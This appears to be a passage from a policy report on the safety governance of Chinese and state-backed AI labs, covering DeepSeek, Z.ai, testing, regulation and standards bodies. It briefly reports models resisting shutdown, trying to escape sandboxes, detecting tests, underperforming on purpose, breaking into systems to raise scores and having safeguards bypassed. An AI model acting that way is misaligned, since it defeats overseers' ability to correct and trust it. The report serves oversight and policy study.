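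A business that uses the model could act on the shutdown result straight away by adding the instruction, but a customer who doesn't know about the 39% has no reason to do so. This is a practical argument for disclosure. DeepSeek may have known about the behaviour before release, but it did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Fangcun's findings.

### Z.ai's promises and results

Z.ai grew out of research at Tsinghua, a public university, and sells heavily to public bodies. It has also made more public promises about frontier safety than other Chinese companies, so its record shows how far such promises lead to results that others can check.

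Z.ai signed a set of frontier safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. By the deadline in February 2025, an independent tracker had found no evidence that the company had implemented any of the five main parts. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) points out that Z.ai's prospectus for investors nevertheless advertised it as the only Chinese company to have signed.

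Tang Jie, a co-founder, made a much larger promise in a July 2026 letter to staff. He wrote that Z.ai planned to commit on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, to interpretability. That is about $1.5 billion, more than twice the highest estimate of what Western donors spend on AI safety in a year. The published extract gives no timetable. Tang wrote the letter while Z.ai was raising about $4 billion by selling shares, and he also had to use it to justify putting long-term research ahead of revenue. A surge in interpretability hiring would be the clearest early sign that Z.ai is following through.

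Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is better evidence of a change in its practices. The company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's coding products, and selected security partners examined it in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Standard that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

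On Z.ai's own service, filters and a program that monitors the model's reasoning look for hacking attempts. Neither comes with the weights, so the company also trained the model itself to refuse malicious requests without refusing legitimate security work. Z.ai didn't say whether it would test the model again with those refusals removed, as the Swiss team did with Apertus. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the result, later found that relatively simple techniques could bypass the safeguards.

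Inferential Gap thinks Z.ai should not have set a date for releasing the weights, because a fixed date limits what a bad test result can change. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the release went ahead after the planned two weeks. The partners may have found nothing serious, or two weeks may have been enough to fix what they found. Only a published account of the tests could show which.

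Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. Before the company acknowledged the model, people had been using it under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, and on other platforms. Companies often test new models anonymously, and the first users can't look up the developer's safety results because they don't know who the developer is.

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework that sets a higher standard than GLM-5.3 appears to have met. They advise developers to measure what a model can do after an attacker has tampered with it, and to treat the same level of dangerous capability more strictly when the weights will be public. They also ask developers to release detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data alongside the weights. If a model reasons at length before answering, they want the developer to state whether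 anyone monitors that reasoning and what risk remains.

In their open-weight framework, Tse and colleagues present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.ai, so this is partly the company's view of itself, and the framework contains no test results for the model. It also leaves out loss of control because the contributors see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. Z.ai could therefore follow the framework closely and still publish nothing about GLM-5.3 trying to leave its sandbox, which Alibaba's researchers saw it do. Companion guidance by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI does cover loss of control.

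State capital doesn't explain Z.ai's recent shift any better than it explains DeepSeek's record. Z.ai already had public-sector customers when it failed to show progress on its Seoul commitments. It began to act after its models became much better at hacking and after it listed on the Hong Kong stock market in January 2026, which gave it more money and more people to reassure. These two companies, neither of them controlled by the state, are weak evidence of what majority state ownership would do.

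### What outside testers can replace

Open weights give outside testers better access than they have to most American models, letting them remove a model's refusals, examine its internal activity and repeat each other's experiments without asking permission. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and took no money, free computing power or special access from the company, so DeepSeek couldn't use them to influence the results.

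| What someone might want to know | Whether outsiders can find out |
|---|---|
| How the released model responds to harmful requests | Yes |
| What it can do without its refusals | Yes, if the weights are public and the testers can afford to run it |
| How well the filters on a hosted service work | Partly, unless the company closes their accounts |
| What it did during training | Only if the lab tells them |
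| Which faults the lab found and whether it fixed them | Only if the lab tells them |

The most useful material in DeepSeek's 2026 papers, such as the forged instructions and the crashed systems, belongs in the fourth row. Outsiders can sometimes find related behaviour in the finished model. In August 2026, the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in a sandbox that accidentally allowed access to some websites, and the model went straight to GitHub. The test filled a gap in Moonshot's own account, though partly by luck.

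Outside tests usually come after people have started using a model. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October, and Fangcun finished testing quickly, on 25 October. But in the week after its release, the model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter alone. Fangcun says its tests began on 4 October, almost two weeks before the release, perhaps because it tested older versions first for comparison.

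Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash-1017 often seemed to do so, which means it might behave differently in normal use. Developers have the same difficulty with their own tests, but unlike outsiders, they can compare the results with records of how the model behaves for real users.

There are also few testers. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes Neo Research as one of the few independent labs that systematically test Chinese models. Some of the others have commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with Z.ai and Fangcun sells safety assessments. Fangcun's report is nevertheless encouraging, because a Beijing organisation published serious criticism of China's most famous AI company and the state press quoted its chief executive.

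Testers with limited time tend to choose models that are popular or unusually powerful. Fangcun cited V4.1 Flash-1017's popularity on OpenRouter, and Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted the most capable models for its own reports. A state-backed lab with few outside users may therefore face neither testing by others nor pressure from customers. If it doesn't publish safety results for its own models, there may be no published results at all.

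## What regulation requires of state-backed labs and who enforces it

Governments can require labs to test their models for dangers that customers don't ask about, but China mostly hasn't. Its rules apply mainly to AI services offered to the public, so a state-backed lab that does research and publishes model weights has few legal duties, however powerful its models are. The European Union does require tests of the most powerful models, though a public institute might try to claim a research exemption. Enforcement is also a problem because governments tend to be more lenient with public bodies than with companies.

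### Duties, standards and guidance

A binding duty is something a developer must do or face a penalty. A standard describes in detail how to do something, such as test a chatbot, and is compulsory only when a law makes it so. Official guidance sets out what a government wants, with no penalty for ignoring it.

The prefix of a Chinese national standard shows its status. GB standards are mandatory, GB/T standards are recommended, and GB/Z standards are technical guidance. In July 2026, iXBT.com's *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов* reported on GB/Z 185-2026, a new standard for registering AI agents and controlling what they can access. Because it is technical guidance, developers are not legally required to follow it.

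Chinese chatbot developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. This requirement comes from a recommended standard, but it can be hard to avoid because officials use the standard when they decide whether to approve a product.

News reports often blur the difference between binding rules and policy guidance. Reuters wrote that Chinese guidelines from May 2026 "require" developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. But the document's title includes the term "implementation opinions", according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Chinese ministries use such opinions to set out policy and usually leave penalties to other rules.

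### China's rules for public services

China's main binding rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them with six other bodies in 2023. A provider must use lawfully obtained training data, protect users' inputs, label generated images and video, and handle complaints. If it finds illegal content, it must stop the model from producing more, retrain the model if necessary, and tell the authorities. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm. Officials can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

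Companies take the measures seriously. In 2023 they delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished writing the measures, according to Reuters, and released several major products once the measures took effect that August.

Article 2 limits the measures to services for the public in mainland China. It exempts organisations, including companies, universities and research institutes, that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The exemption applies regardless of who owns the organisation. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both public institutions, were among the first developers to get approval for public services in August 2023. They would not have needed approval if they had used their models only internally.

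Article 2 doesn't mention open weights, but Chinese experts generally think publishing them doesn't count as providing a service. A group of them argued in *Science* in 2025 that China helps innovation by regulating service providers while exempting scientific research and the open release of models. According to AI Safety in China, the group included the lead drafters of two proposals for a Chinese AI law, as well as staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, two companies that publish weights and benefit from this reading. The group also wanted "a more cautious approach" to open release of the most advanced models.

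Enforcement follows the priorities of the measures. Local penalties in 2025 were mainly for poor content control and missing registrations, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law-firm review. Shanghai's cyberspace office had major platforms remove more than 820,000 items and take more than 2,700 AI agents offline by June 2025. An inspector can find an unregistered chatbot by looking at a website, but testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack takes specialists and computing power, and the measures don't require that test.

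Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model). According to the summary of her account in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. This leaves safety work at a state-backed lab that doesn't offer services to the public largely to the lab's own staff and funders.

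In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that do apply to such labs. The measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they go ahead, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase.

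An ethics committee could in principle stop a lab from training a dangerous model. But the committee is part of the lab, so its members may have to reject a project their own director wants. An institution can pay an outside centre to do the review instead, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. Mondaq reports that the 2025 draft put three kinds of work in that group: systems that merge humans and machines, systems that can steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making. Because these categories describe what a system is for, a general-purpose model might not fit any of them, even if it were the most capable in the world.

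### Whether any Chinese rule depends on capability

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add Article 20, which covers AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power, improving ethics rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and assessment. It is in a chapter about what the government will do, and AI Safety in China concludes that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. A ministry could still cite the article when requesting a safety budget.

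The AI Safety Governance Framework deals with frontier risk much more directly. Its publisher, TC260, is the national cybersecurity standards committee and works under the CAC's guidance. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covered open-source models and catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It included the danger that models could give terrorists knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used.

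Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes, companies and two bodies linked to the internet regulator helped write it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that refused to shut down, did badly on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke into outside systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that people may not be able to foresee or control the direction this takes. It also points out that the developer of an open model can't repair every copy.

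The same document makes the promotion of innovation its first priority. It also lists foreign export controls on chips and software among AI's inherent safety risks. A lab that helped to replace American chips with Chinese ones could therefore say it was reducing an officially recognised safety risk. The ambiguity of *anquan* also appears in this document, which is the government's main one on the subject.

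Version 3.0 has no legal force and sets no deadline for compliance. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry described the framework as setting out recommendations. OhmyNews's *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* (2026), a Korean commentary, says officials refer to the framework when they assess products for registration. That would give it some indirect force over public services, but not over a lab with nothing to register.

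No binding Chinese rule yet sets duties according to how capable a model is. The framework's "level of intelligence" comes closest, but it is only one of three factors in nonbinding guidance. A mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents could change this. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported in July that the authorities had approved the project. The standard might, however, apply to agents as a type of product rather than to the most capable models as such.

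China doesn't have a general AI law, which could go further. AI Safety in China reports that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want developers of foundation models to monitor and prevent catastrophic loss of control. A Chinese diplomat said in August 2026 that research on broader legislation was speeding up. But two articles in state media that April had argued against a single AI law, saying it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

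The clearest Chinese rule linking release to capability comes from DeepSeek, a private company. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, DeepSeek published a policy with three levels in December 2026. It can release the weights of a model that is weaker than the best open-weight model. A model that equals or beats the best open-weight model needs a risk analysis, explicit approval and tests without its safeguards before release. If a model reaches the world frontier, DeepSeek will keep the weights private unless it can show a sufficient margin of safety.

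The first level of DeepSeek's policy compares a model with the best open model. The Swiss team also relied on comparison when it released Apertus despite some faults. If the best open model is already dangerous, a slightly weaker one could pass and still be dangerous. DeepSeek can also change the policy at any time, but it has promised more here than Chinese law requires of it or any state-backed lab.

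### The EU's exemptions for research and open source

The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the model reaches the market. Together, these exemptions cover a university that trains and studies a model but never releases it.

Publishing the weights makes the first exemption hard to claim, because anyone can then use the model for any purpose. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. A public body can also be a provider under the Act, even if it provides the model for free.

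It is unclear whether a public institute that releases a model is supplying it to the market, which the Act defines as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free. A company that gives away a model to attract customers is doing business, but a publicly funded institute that gives one away to help researchers might argue that it isn't. EU product law doesn't automatically exempt non-profits, and an institute that regularly publishes models for businesses to use would have a weaker case than one that did so once.

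The open-source exemption removes only two of the four main duties that providers of general-purpose models normally have. If a model's licence is free and open and its weights are public, the provider doesn't have to keep technical documentation or give information to companies that build on the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A licence that allows only non-commercial use doesn't qualify.

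A model with systemic risk loses this relief. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to have systemic risk, though its provider can try to show that it is an exception. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for an institute with no sales is therefore €15 million.

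The amount of computing power used to train a model is a crude measure of its capability. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. AI Singapore's adaptation of Nvidia's model needed far less. A small public lab can therefore release a strong model without taking on a provider's duties, if the original developer has met its own obligations.

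### One release under both sets of rules

Suppose a public institute trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens), this takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than twice the EU threshold. The institute publishes the weights under a free licence but doesn't run a chatbot or sell anything.

| | If Chinese rules apply | If EU rules apply |
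|---|---|---|
| Before training | Ethics committee reviews the project | No review under the AI Act, but notice to the Commission once the institute knows it will cross the threshold |
| Official approval to publish the weights | Not required | Not required |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Recommended | Required |
| Technical documentation | Recommended | Required, since the open-source exemption no longer applies |
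| Public summary of the training data | Not required | Required |
| If the institute adds a public chatbot | The Interim Measures apply, with an assessment and registration | Further rules on transparency apply |

Most of the requirements in the EU column apply only if the release counts as commercial activity. If it doesn't, the institute has few obligations under either set of rules.

In China, the duties fall on organisations that build on the institute's model, rather than on the institute itself. A company that uses the model for a public chatbot must register the service and test it with the question bank, and its tests will mostly cover content. Someone who downloads the model to plan a cyberattack won't register anything, so nobody has a duty to test for that risk, even though it most needs testing.

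Chinese courts could give the institute some reason to be careful. In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued its first opinion on AI disputes. Under the opinion, a developer is liable only if it is at fault, unless another law sets a stricter rule. Judges should consider what the developer did to prevent harm and what was technically possible, and should distinguish between open and closed models when they divide responsibility. A developer that gives away code modules and publicly explains their functions and safety risks may get some relief. It is unclear whether a court would treat weights as code. If it did, the institute would have a reason to disclose its models' risks, which it would first have to know about.

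The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers that place a model on the European market, so a Chinese institute whose weights Europeans can download might have to run tests for the Commission that its own government only recommends. The Commission could demand information or order the institute to withdraw the model from the European market. It couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded, and it would have difficulty collecting a fine from a foreign public body.

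### When governments regulate governments

A fine reduces a company's profits, but a fine on a public lab moves money from one public account to another, and the lab's director may not lose anything. The lab can also complain to the ministry that funds it, which may have more influence than the regulator. Most of the evidence on whether regulators are softer on public bodies comes from pollution regulation, because factories and power plants have had clear limits and official records for decades.

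*When Governments Regulate Governments* (David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private organisations that do the same job under the same law. It uses American records from 2000 to 2011 on more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and from 2010 to 2013 on more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act.

| | Power plants and hospitals | Water utilities |
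|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules | Public ones 9% more likely to be out of compliance, and 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation | Public ones had 14% more health violations, and were 29% more likely to commit a monitoring violation |
| Punishment after a violation | Public ones 1% less likely to face a punitive sanction, and 20% less likely to face a fine | Public ones 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

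Most of these differences are modest. If 10% of private plants were out of compliance, about 11% of public ones would be. Behaviour differed most in monitoring violations, where a utility fails to test its water or report the results. A comparable failure at an AI lab would be never testing its model for dangerous capabilities.

Konisky and Teodoro argue that public managers find it harder to pay for compliance, since voters dislike higher water bills, and easier to resist regulation through politics. Part of the gap could have other causes, since nobody assigned owners to utilities at random, and cities may have been left with old systems that no company wanted to buy. The comparison applies best to AI where a rule is specific and someone keeps records. In China, the rules for research labs are mostly vague and compliance mostly goes unrecorded, so a regulator would have little to enforce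 even if it treated everyone alike.

*Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation* (Hua Wang and co-authors, 2003) examines factories in China, a setting closer to the one that Chinese labs face. A national schedule set the charges that factories owed for their pollution, but factories could bargain with the local environmental authority and pay less. The study measured each factory's bargaining power by the gap between what it should have paid and what it did pay.

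State-owned factories had more bargaining power than private ones. Being in financial trouble also gave factories more bargaining power, presumably because officials feared closures. Factories had less when their pollution affected the public more, which suggests that complaints made officials stricter.

The local authorities in that study depended on local governments that also wanted the factories to stay open. Shanghai has a similar overlap today, because the city supports Shanghai AI Laboratory and its cyberspace office supervises AI services there. But the CAC is far more powerful than an environmental bureau of the 1990s, and a chatbot that broke political rules would get little leniency for having a state-backed owner. Leniency is more likely on matters that the leadership cares less about and that draw no complaints. A lab that publishes only weights has few users to complain, and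 the people its models might endanger don't know they are at risk.

The American nuclear weapons programme is the closest comparison for rare but severe accidents. For four decades, the agency that made the weapons, first the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy, also judged whether its own factories were safe. Secrecy kept most outsiders away, and production targets came first. By the late 1980s the department had shut down its ageing reactors in South Carolina over safety concerns, and soil and water at several sites were badly contaminated. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts. The company that ran it for the department later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

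Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee the Department of Energy from outside. Its five members can inspect sites, demand information and publish recommendations, but they can't fine anyone or close a building. The secretary of energy must publicly accept or reject each recommendation. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio couldn't fine the department for past violations of pollution laws, but Congress changed the hazardous waste law that year to let states fine the department under that law.

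The department adopted more formal safety rules after 1988 and answered the board's criticisms in writing, which it hadn't had to do before. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the board, because the Cold War ended at the same time. Rocky Flats stopped making weapons parts in 1989, which would probably have reduced accidents there even without the board. The department also never fully accepted the arrangement. In 2018 it issued an order limiting the board's access to sites and information, and Congress had to pass a law to protect that access.

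This is a single case with no comparison group, so it is limited evidence about AI. It shows how an outside body can have influence without the power to punish. This one had a legal mandate, its own specialists and the right to publish its findings. China could easily give such a body its own specialists. The legal mandate and the right to publish would be harder to replicate, since no Chinese body has a comparable right to criticise a ministry in public and wait for an answer.

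### Who writes and runs the tests in China

In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, to write national standards. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT (which handles cybersecurity emergencies), a research institute of the police ministry, a national centre for security testing, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank.

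| Who | Job | Connection to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Approves public services and guides TC260 | Some local offices supervise labs that their own city supports |
| TC260's AI safety group | Drafts standards | Its chair runs a lab that trains models |
| CAICT | Tests models, issues certificates and helps to write standards | Belongs to the industry ministry and runs the secretariat of an industry alliance |
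| Ethics committees | Review projects before they start | Usually part of the institution they review |

Zhou could use his position to help his lab by steering the group towards tests the lab invented or thresholds its models already meet. He could also leave research institutes alone and concentrate on the companies that compete with them. None of this would require bad faith, because people naturally think the methods they know are the right ones. The lab's staff also help explain policy to the public. When version 2.0 of the safety framework came out, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the lab, praised it as a "major leap" on the regulator's own website, as People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* reports.

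The case for appointing Zhou is that very few people in China have tested models for deception, self-replication or hacking ability, and many of them work at his lab. A committee made up only of officials and network-security experts would probably write standards about data leaks and forbidden content, which it already understands. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to AI Safety in China. He has to persuade four vice-chairs from state bodies, which limits how far he could favour his own lab.

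Companies help to write standards almost everywhere, and they have the same conflict when they do. TC260's January 2026 draft guide on using AI safely lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group among its drafters, alongside two large banks, the National Health Commission's statistics centre and government testers. WG9 has also admitted Concordia AI, which doesn't build leading models. Broad membership makes it harder for one lab to write the rules to suit itself, but it doesn't help much if every member would prefer light rules.

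The group's priorities so far are practical. TC260's list for 2026 covers agent safety, guardrails, data protection, human-like chatbots, and methods for grading applications and judging how well an organisation manages security. Its 90-page report on agents proposes eight standards, with a basic security framework first among the urgent ones. It mostly deals with leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. Businesses would want most of this work anyway. The 2026 list has no separate entry for dangerous-capability tests of new models.

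CAICT has a different conflict from Zhou, whose lab might have to obey the standards he writes. It doesn't compete to build leading models, but it depends on developers' cooperation. ChinAI reports that CAICT invited companies to register their models for the 2026 tests, planned to test them in June and July, and promised certificates and published results. A company that expects to do badly can stay away. CAICT has also led work on voluntary safety commitments and plans to check them partly by testing, according to IT之家, so a bad result could embarrass its own programme.

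In July 2025 CAICT tested the security of 15 coding models and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, the best rating. But CAICT usually doesn't name the models, so customers can't avoid the two high-risk ones and the public can't put pressure on their developers. All 15 came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, so a state-backed lab would learn nothing about its own models from the results.

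The range of published tests has also varied. CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about whether a model wanted power or was hostile to humanity. A year later, its quarterly update reported only on made-up answers, as ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out. Version 2.0, from February 2026, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. Running a benchmark on models whose developers may object is much harder than writing one, and the tests CAICT announced for the first half of that year covered only part of the new range. It didn't say when it would do the rest.

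CAICT may soon add another role, as it is considering a centre that would carry out ethics reviews for other institutions. The rules forbid such a centre from doing both the first review and the expert review of the same project, so Chinese regulators already recognise that nobody should check their own work. Applying that principle to WG9 would keep Zhou out of decisions on tests that his lab designed and let another body test the lab's models.

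Moving the work to a body with no ties to any lab would remove the conflict of interest but probably lose the expertise, at least for some years. The American nuclear board built independent expertise by hiring its own engineers from a profession with thousands of members. China has far fewer frontier-safety researchers. For now, having Zhou as chair is probably better than having nobody there who knows the subject, as long as somebody else runs the tests and publishes the names.

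A standard that required research institutes to test for dangerous capabilities before they publish weights would be the best evidence that the arrangement works. It would bind Shanghai AI Laboratory, give the lab a reason to run its own tests on InternLM, and cover the releases that Article 2 leaves out. To make it compulsory, the government would have to issue it as a mandatory standard or write it into a law. Zhou's group can propose either step but can't make the decision.

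## Whether international engagement changes what labs do

Chinese law doesn't require Shanghai AI Laboratory to test its models for dangerous capabilities before publishing them, but foreign scientists and governments might persuade it to. Chinese experts have been signing joint safety statements with foreign colleagues since 2023, and in May 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to resume talks on AI risk. Contacts like these could raise a state-backed lab's safety investment in four ways:

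- The lab can borrow tests and software from abroad, which makes safety work cheaper.
- The lab, or its government, may do the work to gain respect abroad.
- Foreign attention can give safety advocates more influence over the officials who set the lab's budget.
- A government may accept a cost, such as slower releases, because a rival government accepts it too.

International engagement has had the clearest results where labs borrow foreign tools, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did with British testing software. Before the lab's 2025 report, Chinese researchers had done little work on strategic deception or on whether AI could spread knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons, according to AI Frontiers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the lab's choice of risks and methods had moved closer to British and American practice. Borrowing doesn't necessarily raise spending on testing,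 because a lab that gets its tests for free can use the savings to test more or simply reduce its budget.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would explain how the company measured severe risks, what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

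Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. MiniMax and Lee Kai-Fu's 01.AI joined later, so Z.ai's claim to be the only Chinese signatory is true only of the original list. When AI Frontiers reviewed their record in 2025, none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise.

| Developer | Connection to a state | Signed | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser | Yes | Published in February 2025 |
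| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi government body | Yes | None apparent by late 2025 |
| Z.ai | Public-sector customers | Yes | None by the deadline, co-wrote general guidance in 2026 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-founded | No | Published with Concordia AI in July 2025 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-founded | No | None apparent |

Signing was a poor guide to what these developers did. The Technology Innovation Institute signed but apparently published no framework, while Shanghai AI Laboratory did not sign but published a detailed one. However, the Shanghai document is a guideline for developers generally, and it's unclear whether the lab has promised to apply it to its own models. G42 is the only signatory in the table that clearly met the deadline. It sells AI services and has Microsoft as an investor, so it had commercial reasons to look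 responsible.

Publishing a framework doesn't require much either. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 of the signatories' frameworks, including G42's, against 65 criteria based on how dangerous industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices found across the 12 would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies gave a number for the risk they would accept, or named a capability that would make them pause development.

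Comparing two Chinese companies gives a rough test of whether signing had a delayed effect. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul, helped write its guidance for open-weight models in November 2026. DeepSeek, which didn't sign, published its three-level release policy a month later. If anything, DeepSeek went further, because its policy covers its own releases. Both companies acted when their models were becoming much more capable, which probably explains the timing better than a promise only one of them had made.

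### The Chinese industry commitments

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, released its own commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be transparent about their models and advance frontier safety research.

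A revised version came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) compares the two texts. The sixth commitment, on frontier research, now also covered preventing frontier risks and assessing misuse in high-risk situations, but it didn't define those risks and no longer mentioned agents. A new seventh commitment was to take part in international discussions of safety, which a company could do by sending someone to a conference.

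Accounts conflict over whether DeepSeek signed the revised version. AI Frontiers reports that it did not. Concordia AI reports that five companies, Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE, had joined the original 17 signatories, which would include DeepSeek. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek signed only the first version and CAICT's website lists everyone who has signed either one.

Companies made these commitments, and the descriptions of the signatories don't mention research institutes. Some of the companies have large state shareholders. A group backed by the Shenzhen city government bought Honor from Huawei in 2020, and state-owned companies hold part of ZTE's main shareholder. But these two companies sell phones and network equipment. The director of Shanghai AI Laboratory helps lead the association that launched the revised version, but his lab seems to have made no equivalent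 promise.

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies carried out the commitments they had signed, and by July it had published short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the summaries too general to show what any one company did. Nobody can compare a company's safety work before and after it signed without the company's name, a date and a figure.

### An association without a laboratory

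The China AI Safety and Development Association grew out of foreign contacts. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s, with little official support. In 2023, Chinese experts signed an international statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and China sent a delegation to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Singer and colleagues argue that these events made the subject respectable in Beijing. Britain and the United States then created AI safety institutes, and China had no equivalent body to send to their meetings.

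A group of well-connected experts, including Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, launched the association in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Many observers had expected China to create a testing body instead. In July 2024, a major Communist Party meeting had called for an "AI safety supervision system", which sounded like a domestic regulator.

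The association represents China abroad, advises the government and organises events, but it doesn't test models. Singer and colleagues suggest that a loose network saved the government from choosing between institutions that all wanted the leading role. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing academy and CAICT already ran tests, so giving the association a laboratory would have meant taking work from some of its members. The network also let China join the international discussion without placing new limits on developers, at a time when its leaders wanted AI to speed up growth.

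Its lack of a budget follows from the same design, since a network of this kind needs few resources. The lack of a budget also makes the government's support hard to measure. In July 2025 an official from the state planning agency confirmed that institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government", but he didn't mention money. Concordia AI describes his statement as the first public confirmation.

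One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a body under the industry ministry that had little previous connection with AI safety. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative support, or may balance the safety experts by representing industry and development.

State backing can also make foreign cooperation harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing academy on its Entity List, which restricts the transfer of American technology to organisations that Washington considers a security risk. The listing doesn't forbid scientists to talk to each other, but an American researcher may not know when a conversation about testing methods counts as a transfer of technology. A private lab with no government ties is less likely to have this problem.

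### Scientists and the World AI Conference

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, mainly from China, the United States and Canada. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, they proposed red lines that AI systems should never cross, including copying themselves without permission, helping to make weapons of mass destruction and deceiving their developers. Four months later Zhou Bowen, the new director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for red and yellow lines in his first presentation of the 45-degree principle. The framework his lab published in 2025 used both kinds of line and covered all three dangers.

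This sequence is some of the best evidence that scientific exchange influenced a state-backed lab. Zhou may have reached the same ideas by himself, but he also acted on them. By July 2025 his lab had a reasoning model trained with extra emphasis on safety, a platform for training more such models, and a project on mathematically checking code written by AI agents.

The Beijing academy co-hosted the 2024 meeting, so its leaders heard the same arguments firsthand, but it has not become a major producer of safety research. Exposure to foreign ideas seems to matter mainly at labs whose directors already want to act on them.

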